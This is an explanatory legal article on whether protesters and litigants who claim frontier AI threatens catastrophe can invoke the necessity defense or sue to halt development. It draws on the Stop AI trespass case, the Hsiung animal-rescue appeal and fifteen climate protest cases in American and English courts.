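# Can courts weigh claims that frontier AI threatens imminent catastrophe?

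## What must someone prove to be excused for breaking the law to prevent a disaster?

A defendant who raises the necessity defense argues that the law should excuse or justify a crime because they committed it to prevent a greater harm. The standard examples are fires, floods and storms. Opponents of frontier AI have recently tried to use the defense. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. These opponents make a "catastrophe claim", an assertion in court that frontier AI may cause mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm.

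Two San Francisco cases raised the issue in 2026. In June, a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of the protest group Stop AI, of trespassing and related offenses for blocking the door of OpenAI's offices, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). Before the trial, a member of the group had asserted a "right of necessity" in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. In November, a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Unlike a protester on trial, who wants to be excused for a past act, the nonprofits want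 an order about future conduct.

### The cabin in the blizzard

Suppose a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard breaks the lock on an empty cabin and sleeps there. She has trespassed and damaged someone's property, but almost nobody would want to punish her, for reasons that roughly match the elements of the defense. A broken lock is a smaller harm than a death. The cold would have killed her that night (imminence), getting indoors could reasonably be expected to save her (the causal link), and she had no open shelter or working phone within reach (no lawful alternative). The defense weakens if any of these facts changes. She would be guilty of trespass despite her good motive if there was an unlocked ranger's hut fifty yards further on, or if she broke in during a mild September because forecasters expected a hard winter.

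The hiker does not deny the crime. California courts treat necessity as a public policy decision not to punish someone whose offense the prosecution has proved, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction on the defense. She may still have to pay for the lock. Section 3.01 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state criminal law that the institute adopted in 1962, preserves the cabin owner's civil remedies.

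Lawyers used to call the defense duress when the danger came from another person and necessity when it came from natural forces. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a man who destroys a dike. His defense is duress if somebody threatened to kill him unless he did it, and necessity if he did it to keep a flood off more valuable property. The Court added that modern cases blur the line. This helps an AI protester a little, since the danger she points to comes from the work of companies.

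### Three versions of the test

American law has no single list of elements for the necessity defense. The most generous version, section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm to herself or someone else if three conditions are met: the harm avoided is greater than the one the criminal statute exists to prevent, no other provision already deals with the specific situation, and no legislative purpose to exclude the justification plainly appears. Law professors know this version best, but it has little standing in court. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states never enacted any form of the defense, and that the states that did added significant restrictions.

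Federal judges therefore apply a test developed in earlier court decisions. Those in the western states usually cite *United States v. Aguilar* (1989), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. A defendant must show that she faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser, that she acted to prevent imminent harm, that she reasonably expected her conduct to prevent it, and that she had no legal alternative. Prosecutions in California, including any that arise from protests at AI companies' San Francisco offices, usually fall under state law, and judges in those cases use CALCRIM 3403, a jury instruction that lists six elements of the necessity defense.

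| | Model Penal Code 3.02 | Federal test | California instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Greater than the harm behind the offense | Defendant chose the lesser evil | Significant bodily harm or evil to a person; the act created no greater danger |
| Timing | No express limit | Imminent harm | An emergency |
| Belief | Actual belief, with limits for carelessness | Reasonable, judged objectively | Actual and reasonable |
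| Causal link | Only through the word "necessary" | Separate element | Only through the word "necessary" |
| Lawful alternative | Only through the word "necessary" | No reasonable legal alternative | No adequate legal alternative |
| Defendant's own fault | Recklessness or negligence can defeat the defense | Not among the four elements | Defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency |
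| Burden of proof | Prosecution must disprove, once there is some evidence | Defendant, more likely than not | Defendant, more likely than not |

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code sets no time limit, and the omission looks deliberate because the neighboring section on self-defense does set one. That section allows force only where it is "immediately necessary" against an attack "on the present occasion." Legislatures have not always left the limit out of their own versions of section 3.02. The Hawaii State Legislature's *§703-302 Choice of evils* copies the section almost word for word but changes "a harm or evil" to "an imminent harm or evil."

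California's term, "emergency," is probably not much looser than "imminent." The Judicial Council's notes cite case law that places the threatened harm in necessity cases "in the immediate future," near enough to force a choice but with time to weigh the options. A person who fears a catastrophe at some unknown date would be better off arguing under the Model Penal Code, where she could say that the act was necessary now even though the harm was years away. In a federal or California court, she would first have to show that the harm was near.

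The burden of proof matters almost as much. Under the Model Penal Code, a juror who finds the evidence for and against necessity exactly balanced must acquit, because once there is evidence for the defense, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. In California the same juror must reject the defense, because the defendant has to show that each of its six elements is more likely than not. The current federal jury instruction for the western states, the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, puts the same burden on the defendant.

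These rules don't specify how probable the disaster itself must be. A gas leak with a one-in-ten chance of exploding is surely an emergency. A person who breaks a window to shut it off must prove it more likely than not that there was an emergency and that a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary, but she should not have to prove that an explosion was more likely than not. The wording of the rules therefore doesn't by itself rule out a claim based on a low-probability catastrophe, but it gives judges no method for deciding when a small chance of enormous harm is enough.

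Sincerity also counts for less than protesters may expect. Under section 3.02, a sincere belief can support the defense even if it is mistaken, and a defendant who judged the situation carelessly loses the defense only for crimes that can be proved by showing recklessness or negligence. But the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was greater. The federal test is objective, and the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's instruction applies a reasonableness requirement to imminence, the causal link and legal alternatives. California requires both a sincere belief and good grounds for it.

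### From the motion to the verdict

A defendant has to persuade the judge to allow a necessity defense before a jury can hear evidence for it. The prosecution usually files a pretrial motion to exclude that evidence, and the defense responds with an offer of proof, a summary of the evidence it would present. The judge then decides whether that evidence, if true, would establish the defense. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge reads the offer in the light most favorable to the defendant. Even then, the defense fails if the offer doesn't support every element.

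In *Aguilar*, the defendants belonged to the sanctuary movement, whose religious workers helped Central American refugees enter and stay in the United States. They offered to prove that asylum claims led almost automatically to deportation and that applying was itself dangerous. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of their defense on a single element because, although they had tried to work with the immigration service, they had not gone to court. Salvadorans in California had sued the service and obtained a provisional order soon after filing. The Ninth Circuit used *Aguilar* as a threshold for protesters in *United States v. Schoon*. More recently, it rejected an offer of proof from a defendant named Gutierrez-Barba because, at a minimum, he had not shown that he acted to prevent imminent harm (Ninth Circuit, 2025).

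In *Bailey*, the Supreme Court explained why a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a jury to consider a necessity or duress defense. Four men had escaped from federal custody and blamed threats and conditions in the jail. The Court agreed that jurors, not appellate judges, decide whether a witness is telling the truth. For that reason, it held, the evidence must "meet a minimum standard as to each element of the defense," so that a jury that believed it could lawfully acquit. The escapees were not entitled to a jury instruction on either defense because they had offered no adequate evidence of a genuine effort to surrender once the danger had passed. Jurors had already heard five days of testimony about the jail, so a judge can evidently make this ruling after the evidence as well as before it. But the Court expected trial courts to save time by hearing the testimony about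 surrender first, since it is usually short.

If the judge finds the offer of proof sufficient, the defendant and her witnesses testify, and the prosecution can cross-examine them and call its own witnesses. The judge must then decide whether to instruct the jury on necessity. In California, a judge must give the instruction when the defendant requests it and substantial evidence supports the defense, meaning evidence from which a reasonable jury could find each element more likely than not. Sometimes the judge must give it even without a request. If the jurors find every element proved, they must acquit. If the judge excluded the defense, the defendant can appeal after conviction, and the Ninth Circuit reviews such a ruling without deference to the trial judge.

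### An animal-rescue case

Judge Laura Passaglia exercised this control in *People v. Hsiung*, a prosecution of animal-rights activists in Sonoma County Superior Court, California. Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the group Direct Action Everywhere, stood trial in 2023 over activists' entries onto a chicken farm and a duck farm, where they had removed birds they believed were suffering. At a pretrial hearing in late August or September of that year, Passaglia heard about an hour of argument on which defenses were available and refused to allow the necessity defense.

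Passaglia's main ground was that the necessity defense covers harm to people. Neither side had found any authority extending it to animals, and she was unwilling to create a category with no obvious limit. An AI protester wouldn't have this problem, because a catastrophe claim concerns human lives. The rest of the ruling is much less favorable to the protester. The defense had also argued that the farms endangered the public through salmonella. Passaglia thought this argument generally failed to meet the elements too, but she focused on one of them, the requirement of an immediate emergency.

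She found no specific evidence that the activists believed, when they acted, that contaminated eggs were about to hurt anyone. Their conduct didn't fit that belief either, since they took birds away but did nothing to stop the trucks. She thought that organizing the event in advance was hard to reconcile with a claim of immediate danger. The defense had described the aim in a filing as "exposing the farm's practices," which suggested to her that the activists wanted attention and a future change in regulation. National statistics on salmonella might well matter to policymakers, but "we are not doing a trial on policy." Most of these objections would apply, with little change, to a defense based on the danger of frontier AI.

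The exchange that followed shows how important the offer of proof is. Hsiung told the judge he had thought the parties were arguing about the law, and said he could produce plenty of evidence of a public health emergency. Passaglia replied that she had at least ten written motions in front of her, and that none included an offer of proof about what the defendants knew at the time. She said she would listen at trial for anything that might change her mind, but the defense was not to elicit it.

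The appeal did not change her ruling on necessity, though the court's reasons may have differed from hers. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Application for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) supported Hsiung, and its lawyer, Berry, wanted the court to recognize animal cruelty as a "significant evil" that can justify emergency intervention. On April 30, 2026, the Court of Appeal rejected the defense as a matter of law and affirmed one misdemeanor trespass conviction, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (2026). Hsiung's group said the justices had nonetheless declined to exclude animals categorically from the defense, Local News Matters (2026) reported.

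The same court reversed his two other convictions, for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The California Farm Bureau's *The People V. Wayne Hsiung* (2026) explains that the trial judge should have let jurors consider Hsiung's belief, mistaken or not, that he was acting within the law. This defense differs from necessity because it concerns what the defendant intended, but it may let in some of the same testimony. Roemer's *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (2026) reported that by July the California Supreme Court had a request to review the case. The state dropped the reversed charges in August, according to the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026).

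California judges do let juries consider some unusual necessity claims. The notes to CALCRIM 3403, the state's jury instruction on necessity, cite the case of a homeless man who broke an ordinance against sleeping in park areas. The appeal court held that he was entitled to the instruction because lack of sleep was arguably a significant evil and he could not afford to sleep anywhere else. The harm was far smaller than a catastrophe, but it was already happening to him that night, and he could end it by sleeping in the park.

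### When the legislature has already chosen

A necessity defense can fail whatever the facts, because lawmakers have already weighed the two harms. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code includes this limit, and the leading federal example is *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal ban on making and distributing marijuana has no medical necessity exception. According to Supreme Court Case Tracker's summary, *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative*, courts could not create an exception because Congress had already determined that marijuana has no accepted medical use. All eight participating justices agreed with the result, though three did not join the Court's opinion. The ruling applies even in states that permit medical marijuana, according to Doyle's *Marijuana for Medical Purposes* (2003), written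 for the Congressional Research Service.

The defense is also unavailable in California to people who try to interfere with someone else's exercise of a constitutional right. The standard example is a blockade of an abortion clinic.

The implications for AI are less clear. A trespass statute contains no judgment about the dangers of frontier AI, so a prosecutor using the *Oakland* argument would have to find that judgment elsewhere, presumably in a law that permits or regulates the work with those dangers in mind. Legislative silence seems insufficient, at least under the Model Penal Code, where the purpose to exclude the defense must "plainly appear."

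### The same defense abroad

England, Switzerland, Germany and France have their own versions of this defense, and all four require the danger to be close at hand. English courts recognize "duress of circumstances," which excuses a person who reasonably believed that she had to break the law to escape an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Article 17 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes an offense lawful if it saved a legal interest from an immediate danger that could not otherwise be averted, and if the interests it protected were of higher value. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code also requires a present danger that could not otherwise be averted, but the protected interest must substantially outweigh the one harmed, and the act must be an appropriate means. Under article 122-7 of the French Penal Code, a person who faces a present or imminent danger to herself, to others or to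 property is not criminally responsible for an act necessary to protect them, unless the means are disproportionate to the threat.

### Two ways into court

Someone who has broken no law can also make a catastrophe claim by suing an AI company in civil court. The November 2026 plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also allege a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety.

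Such plaintiffs first need standing, which means a sufficient injury or interest of their own. A criminal defendant doesn't need to show standing, because the state has brought her to court. The plaintiffs must then show that the companies' conduct is legally wrongful. This civil test is harder in one respect, because a protester who is mistaken about the danger can still win if her mistake was reasonable, while a plaintiff's reasonable fear does not make the companies' conduct wrongful. It is easier in another respect, because suing is a lawful alternative and the plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that they had none.

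Timing matters again if plaintiffs seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct while the lawsuit is being decided, because the judge will consider how likely they are to win and what harm would occur before the case ends. An injunction could stop the work itself, whereas an acquittal frees one defendant without requiring any company to do anything.

The two routes are connected. The sanctuary workers in *Aguilar* lost their defense because they could have sued, and a prosecutor can now make the same argument against an AI protester by pointing to a lawsuit that someone has already filed.

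## What happened when climate protesters used the defense?

Protesters who claim necessity in federal courts in the western United States must overcome *United States v. Schoon*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision. On December 4, 1989, thirty people entered the Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted "keep America's tax dollars out of El Salvador," and splashed simulated blood on the counters, walls and carpet. Police arrested them after they ignored several orders to leave. Three of them argued at trial that they had acted to prevent more bloodshed in El Salvador. The trial judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but would not consider the defense, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed.

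The trial judge had rejected the necessity defense because the danger was not immediate, the protest would not end it, and lawful alternatives existed. The appeals court could have relied on those grounds alone, but it went further and held that the defense is never available for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the object of the protest. The Tucson protesters were not objecting to the rule against obstructing a tax office, whereas the civil rights protesters who sat at segregated lunch counters engaged in direct disobedience because they broke the rule they opposed. The court also counted blocking a law's execution in a specific case as direct disobedience. Its example was protesters stopping the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city had ordered put into the drinking water.

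### Why the Ninth Circuit adopted a flat ban

The court began with the balance of harms. It reasoned that a political protester's most immediate aim is to remove a law or policy, and that a court cannot recognize the existence of a validly enacted policy as a harm. It also considered the deaths that might result from the policy too general to count, borrowing the requirement of a particular injury from the law of standing. Without a recognized harm to prevent, the protester cannot show that the crime was the lesser harm.

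The causal link failed because obstructing a tax office could help Salvadorans only if Congress then changed its policy, and the protesters did not control Congress. A prisoner who flees a burning cell, by contrast, saves himself by that act alone. The protesters also could not show that they lacked lawful alternatives. Congress can always change a policy, so petitioning it is always an alternative, however poor the odds. The court found this principle implicit in its earlier decision about Dorrell, who had trespassed on an air force base to protest the MX missile and had said that lobbying was futile.

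The court in *Schoon* left imminence out of its reasoning because it thought some indirect protests do concern imminent harms. So a protester who could prove that disaster was days away would still lose under that ruling.

The court gave several reasons for a ban, even though a case-by-case test would nearly always produce the same result. A ban would save trial judges time and keep them from ruling on matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Protesters would know before they broke the law that they could not use the defense, and judges would not be tempted to distort the doctrine in ways that harmed ordinary defendants. The court also distrusted the protesters' motive, which it described as "gaining notoriety for a cause." Judge Fernandez agreed with the result but thought the circuit's earlier decisions did not permit a ban. He expected protesters to keep losing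 without one.

*Schoon* concerned American foreign policy, and the court framed its conclusion in terms of "congressional policies." A protester at a company's gate could answer that she wants to stop a private project, not repeal a statute, and that the harm she fears is physical. That is a fair reply on the balance of harms, but it helps her less with the defense's other elements. Congress could always regulate the company, and a blockade has little lasting effect unless the company or the government decides to stop the project.

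Federal trial judges in the Ninth Circuit must follow *Schoon*. State judges, including those in San Francisco, may disregard it, and they have split. The Montana Supreme Court applied it in 2020 to a man who had shut down a private oil pipeline. In Washington, one division of the state's intermediate appeals court allowed a climate protester's defense in 2019 without mentioning *Schoon*. Another division disagreed the next year in *State of Washington v. Spokane County Dist. Court*, reasoning that "persuasive authority" was against the defense in civil disobedience cases. The Washington Supreme Court took up that conflict, over when a protester has run out of reasonable legal alternatives, in *State v. Spokane County Dist. Court* (2021). Trial judges in Minnesota, Massachusetts and Oregon have let climate protesters present necessity evidence.

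### Fifteen climate cases

Anti-nuclear activists developed the political version of the necessity defense in the 1970s, according to Legal Planet's *Asserting “Climate Necessity” in Defense of Civil Disobedience* (2020). Two years after *Schoon*, Cavallaro (1993) titled an article on the ruling *The Demise of the Political Necessity Defense*, but climate protesters revived the defense in state courts.

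The table sorts fifteen American and English cases by how far the defense got. The English defendants mostly relied on "lawful excuse," a statutory defense to criminal damage that overlaps with necessity but is easier to meet in some respects.

| Outcome | Case | Court and year | Defense admitted? | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred before trial | Foster, pipeline valve | North Dakota trial court, 2017 | No | Jury | Convicted on most counts |
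| | Higgins, pipeline valve | Montana Supreme Court, 2020 | No | Jury | Convicted; affirmed |
| | Ward, pipeline valve | Washington Court of Appeals, 2019 | No | Two juries | No verdict, then convicted; reversed |
| | JPMorgan windows | English Crown Court, 2024 and 2026 | No | Two juries | No verdict, then acquitted |
| Evidence heard, instruction refused | Delta 5, rail blockade | Washington trial court, 2016 | Evidence only | Jury | Convicted of trespass |
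| | Shell headquarters | English Crown Court, 2021 | Judge told jury there was no defense | Jury | Acquitted |
| Decided on the merits | Kingsnorth power station | English Crown Court, 2008 | Yes, as protection of property | Jury | Acquitted |
| | Gas power plant blockade | New York trial court, 2017 | Yes | Judge | Convicted |
| | AIM gas pipeline | New York trial court, 2018 | Yes | Judge | Three cleared; three discharged without penalty |
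| | West Roxbury pipeline | Massachusetts trial court, 2018 | Yes | Judge | Not responsible |
| | Burning Pink paint | English Crown Court, 2023 | Only as belief in consent | Jury | Acquitted |
| | HSBC windows | English Crown Court, 2023 | Only as belief in consent | Jury | Acquitted |
| Ended on other grounds | Klapstein, pipeline valves | Minnesota trial court, 2018 | Yes | Judge | Dismissed for lack of evidence of damage |
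| | Portland rail blockade | Oregon trial court, 2020 | Yes | Jury | No verdict; charges dropped |
| | London train protest | English Crown Court, 2021 | Jury considered protest rights instead | Jury | Acquitted |

These cases are not a fair sample. Most trial rulings go unpublished, and those that become known are often ones that activists, their lawyers or reporters publicized. Even researchers can struggle to find them. Rausch (2019), who surveyed American cases, thanked a lawyer at the Climate Defense Project for "hard to retrieve court documents." A count of wins and losses would therefore mean little. Megret and Khoday (2024) describe judges as wary of these defenses, with hints of a new openness, and the table is consistent with both.

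The New York cases show that protesters can get a hearing and still be convicted. Six people blocked the construction site of a gas-fired power plant, and the judge convicted them even though he acknowledged that its pollution would be "significant and contrary to New York State's policies on global warming," as Truthout reported. In the AIM pipeline case, protesters spent more than 16 hours inside a section of pipe destined for a site near a nuclear power plant. According to Haub Law's *Unconditional discharge imposed in Professor David Dorfman's AIM pipeline protester case*, three of them won dismissal during the trial, while the other three had to rely on necessity. The judge gave those three an unconditional discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

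Trial courts elsewhere have accepted the defense at least once. *Punishing the Last Citizens?* lists a 2019 Michigan case alongside decisions from Lausanne, Lyon and Flensburg.

### The same protest in four states

On October 11, 2016, activists closed valves on five pipelines that carried oil from Canada's tar sands, at sites in Minnesota, Montana, North Dakota and Washington. They phoned the pipeline companies first to warn them, The Intercept (2018) reported. Prosecutors charged eleven people, according to MPR News (2017). The defendants had done nearly the same thing on the same day for the same reason, so their cases allow an unusually close comparison of how different courts handled them.

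Michael Foster closed a valve on the Keystone pipeline in North Dakota while Samuel Jessup filmed him. The trial judge excluded the necessity defense on three elements, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Foster*. The judge thought no reasonable person could conclude from the offer of proof that the men lacked a legal alternative, or that the harms of climate change were "imminent and certain to occur absent defendants' acts." Requiring certainty is stricter than the usual test. The judge also found that expert testimony on the success of nonviolent protest did not establish a direct causal link.

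After a week of trial and five hours of deliberation, jurors convicted Foster of criminal mischief, conspiracy and trespass but acquitted him of reckless endangerment, according to High Plains Reader's *A valve turner's trial* (2017). They convicted Jessup of conspiracy. The judge sentenced Foster to three years in prison, with two deferred, and Jessup to two years, all deferred. Foster's lawyer told reporters he would not challenge the exclusion of the defense, according to MPR News' *Activist weighing appeal after pipeline protest conviction* (2017).

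Leonard Higgins, a retired information technology manager, did appeal. He had cut three chains at a site near Big Sandy, Montana, and turned the valve by hand. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Leonard Higgins* (2020) rests mainly on an unusual state statute that merges necessity, duress and related defenses into a single defense of "compulsion." The older necessity defense survives only for some prison escapes. At trial, the judge had asked Higgins whether he ever felt the pipeline company was directly threatening his life. That question makes sense for compulsion but is hard to apply to a claim about climate change.

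Higgins also lost under *Schoon*, whose four-part test he had invoked before trial. The justices held that his protest was indirect because he had no objection to the laws against trespass and criminal mischief, and they noted that the trial court had found no immediacy. They did not ask whether a ban designed for protests against congressional policy should extend to protests against a privately owned pipeline. Higgins avoided prison but had to pay $3,755.47, mostly for the time of employees who dealt with the shutdown. Prosecutors had sought more than $25,000, including about $20,000 for better chains at every pump station the company owned in the United States and Canada.

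In Minnesota, Annette Klapstein and Emily Johnston cut the chains at a pipeline valve station, and Steven Liptay filmed. Benjamin Joldersma phoned the company, which then shut the pipeline down remotely. In October 2017 the trial judge ruled that the four could present necessity evidence if it was "focused, direct, and presented in a non-cumulative manner." Prosecutors appealed before trial. In *State of Minnesota vs. Annette Marie Klapstein* (2018), the Minnesota Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal by two votes to one because the state had not shown that the order would have a critical impact on its case. The trial judge had not yet decided which evidence to allow or whether to instruct the jury on necessity. The majority expressly declined to decide whether the defense applied.

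The appellate ruling in this case was about when prosecutors may appeal, though people sometimes cite it as a victory for the climate defense, and Higgins tried to use it that way in Montana. The state supreme court declined review in July 2018, and the trial began that October, with the defense limited to five experts who had to testify in person. Jurors never heard the experts. On the second day, after the prosecution had closed its case, the judge dismissed the charges against three of the activists because there was too little evidence that they had damaged the pipeline, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Klapstein*.

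### Why excluding Ward's evidence violated the Constitution

Kenneth Ward cut a padlock at a Kinder Morgan site in Burlington, Washington, and closed a valve. The trial judge excluded all his evidence for a necessity defense. The first jury could not reach a verdict. Before the second trial, Ward offered eight expert witnesses and asked the judge to reconsider, but the judge refused. The second jury convicted him of burglary but could not agree on a sabotage charge.

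In *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed Ward's burglary conviction under the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a defendant the right to present a defense. That right does not cover irrelevant evidence, but the court concluded that Ward's offer of proof, read in the light most favorable to him, could support each element of necessity under Washington law. Necessity was his only defense, so excluding the evidence for it left him with nothing to argue.

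Washington's test made the defense easier to raise than it would have been in federal court. The test has no separate imminence element, and it requires that the defendant reasonably believed the crime was necessary to "avoid or minimize" a harm. Ward did not have to show that he had reduced the harm. Jurors would decide whether his belief was reasonable, and they could weigh his past successes with civil disobedience and the experts' testimony about its effects.

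The court took almost the opposite view from *Schoon* on lawful alternatives. Under Washington precedent, a defendant can show that he had no reasonable alternative by pointing to "a history of futile attempts." Ward said he had worked on environmental problems for more than 40 years and that most of his efforts had failed. His experts would have testified that the fossil fuel industry's political influence made the usual channels useless. The Ninth Circuit treats the possibility of persuading Congress as an alternative in every such case, but the Washington judges thought a jury might find it illusory.

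The prosecution argued that any error was harmless because Ward had testified that he could take legal steps and was still taking them. He had added that "alone they are insufficient." The judges called this the closest question in the case, but decided that he was describing ineffective alternatives rather than admitting that reasonable ones existed.

The ruling still allows a judge to exclude evidence meant only to produce jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone they believe to be guilty. The court said that if Ward had been protesting global warming as a whole, his effect on it would have been so tiny that the act could only be symbolic, and the trial judge could have excluded the evidence. Ward avoided this because he had also named narrower harms: the tar sands oil in that pipeline and the damage that climate change was doing in Washington. A protester who blocks an AI company's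 door for an hour to reduce the risk from frontier AI in general looks much more like someone protesting global warming as a whole.

*Ward* protects a defendant's constitutional right to offer evidence for whatever defense state law recognizes, but it doesn't establish that the Constitution guarantees protesters a necessity defense. Higgins made a similar constitutional argument in Montana and lost because state law gave him no necessity defense to support with evidence.

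### Kingsnorth, West Roxbury and Portland

In October 2007, six Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal-fired power station in southeast England and painted the prime minister's name down the side. Their protest temporarily closed the plant, RNZ reported. Prosecutors charged them with causing £30,000 of criminal damage. On September 10, 2008, a jury at Maidstone Crown Court acquitted all six by a majority, according to *Breaking news*, a post on Greenpeace's website (bex, 2008). It was the first time a court had heard defendants argue that preventing climate damage to property was a lawful excuse, according to a case summary by InforMEA.

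The statute explains much of this result. Under section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse if she damages property to protect other property that she believes is in immediate need of protection, using means she believes are reasonable. Her beliefs must be honest but need not be justified. Dialogue Earth's *UK activists acquitted after coal protest* describes how James Hansen, a leading NASA climate scientist, testified for the activists. Even a juror who doubted his evidence could have acquitted them. A California jury, by contrast, would have had to find their beliefs reasonable as well as honest.

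Nobody knows which argument persuaded the Kingsnorth jurors, because juries give no reasons, and their verdict does not bind other courts. English judges have since limited protesters' use of this defense to damage that could, viewed objectively, protect something. The test comes from a 1989 case in which two protesters had planned to cut the fence of an American naval base in Wales. They argued that the Americans would then close the base, leaving the Soviet Union no reason to attack the area where they lived. The courts found the link between cutting the fence and protecting the area too remote. In 2021 they rejected the defense for a woman who had painted Extinction Rebellion symbols on a council building to press the council to act. The Kingsnorth activists, by contrast, could say that the plant had stopped burning coal for a while.

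The West Roxbury ruling is the clearest American decision in favor of climate protesters, though very little was at stake. Thirteen people who had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline in Boston were due to stand trial in March 2018 for trespass and disorderly conduct, and had planned to call Hansen and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben as witnesses. Prosecutors then reduced the charges to civil infractions, which did not require a trial, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll still let each defendant testify about why the protest was necessary, and she found all thirteen "not responsible," the civil equivalent of not guilty, The Independent reported.

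The judge based her finding partly on the defendants' sustained effort before resorting to civil disobedience, according to a report quoted in EcoWatch's *Boston Judge Acquits 13 Pipeline Protesters in Groundbreaking Decision*. That reasoning resembles *Ward*'s treatment of lawful alternatives. But the experts never testified, the defendants no longer faced criminal convictions, and a trial judge's finding sets no precedent. The prosecutors had also avoided a jury, which may have been their aim.

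A jury did hear the full defense in Portland, Oregon. On April 28, 2019, members of Extinction Rebellion planted a garden on railroad tracks that served an oil terminal owned by Zenith Energy. The five defendants were four retirees and a 20-year-old student, according to Inside Climate News' *Is Climate Change Urgent Enough to Justify a Crime?*. One of them was Ken Ward, who had won his appeal in Washington earlier that month. The defendants admitted their actions and relied on Oregon's version of the necessity defense, "choice of evils," according to their lawyers at the Civil Liberties Defense Center (2020).

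Five of the six jurors voted to acquit, and Judge Heidi Moawad declared a mistrial in February 2020, according to Willamette Week's *Judge Rules a Mistrial in the Case Against Climate Activists* (2020). Two weeks later, prosecutors said they could not proceed with a retrial but did not say why, the Associated Press (2020) reported. One defendant said the decision showed that the defendants' actions were justified, but the prosecutors may simply have doubted that a misdemeanor trespass was worth a second trial. The jury's vote is better evidence than that decision, since five people who had heard the case were unwilling to convict.

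### How England narrowed protest defenses

English protesters later relied on another part of the 1971 Act, which gives a lawful excuse to someone who honestly believes that the owner would have consented to the damage "if he or they had known of the destruction or damage and its circumstances." Byline Times (2024) reported that in 2023 a jury cleared nine women who had broken windows at HSBC's London headquarters. The judge had let them argue that the bank's shareholders would have consented if they had known the scale of the climate crisis and the bank's part in it.

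The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law, using another acquittal as the test case. Such a reference settles the law for later cases but cannot undo the acquittal. Members of the group Burning Pink had thrown pink paint at the offices of four charities and four political parties in 2020. The judge ruled before the trial that no evidence supported necessity or protection of property, but he let jurors consider consent. One defendant, whom the court called C, testified that people at these organizations would have accepted "a bit of pink paint" if they had been emotionally engaged with the climate emergency. The jury acquitted her.

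In *Attorney General’s Reference on a Point of Law No 1 of 2023* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that the word "its" means the circumstances must belong to the damage, not to the person who caused it. The judges gave the example of a stranger who breaks a car window to free a child on a hot day. The child's danger is a circumstance of the damage, and the car's owner would surely want to know about it. In a protest case, the circumstances include the fact that someone caused the damage to protest about climate change, but not the merits, urgency or importance of the cause, and a defendant cannot give evidence about those to support this defense.

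The judges added that a defendant must have been sure the owner would consent. Hoping that the paint would shock the owner into agreement is not enough. They denied making a special rule for protesters, and in form they were right, since they interpreted a statute and did not exclude a class of defendants as *Schoon* does. But they also said that Parliament had not meant to give protesters "free rein to publicise their cause through the criminal courts," which is very close to the Ninth Circuit's complaint about notoriety. They quoted Lord Hoffmann, who in a 2006 decision about protests at military bases described such cases as "litigation as the continuation of protest by other means." Jegatheeswaran (2024) points out in *Climate protests and juries* that the ruling curtails the consent defense without abolishing it.

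In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered conscience at sentencing instead, in *R v Hallam*, a case concerning sixteen members of Just Stop Oil, which campaigns against fossil fuels. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam*, the judges held that conscientious motives are relevant to sentence in every such case and bear on how blameworthy the offender was. Such motives can reduce the punishment but do not excuse the crime.

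English juries have not always accepted these limits. Six health workers cracked windows at JPMorgan's London headquarters during the heatwave of July 2022. The judge withdrew every available defense before their 2024 trial, but the jury could not reach a verdict. On February 16, 2026, a second jury unanimously acquitted all six, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn*. Another jury could not agree on whether to convict two people who sprayed orange paint on departure boards at Heathrow Airport in July 2024, and the judge scheduled a retrial for May 2026, according to Just Stop Oil's *Heathrow paint spraying trial ends with a hung jury*.

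### Should juries hear the defense?

Advocates of letting juries decide usually begin with the right to a jury trial. Lambek (1987), in *Necessity and International Law*, argued that judges denied peace activists that right by excluding their evidence and witnesses. Long and Hamilton (2019), in *The Climate Necessity Defense*, extended the criticism to climate cases, where they saw "judicial error." On this view, whether a danger was imminent enough and whether a protester had reasonable alternatives are questions of fact, like whether a driver was going too fast.

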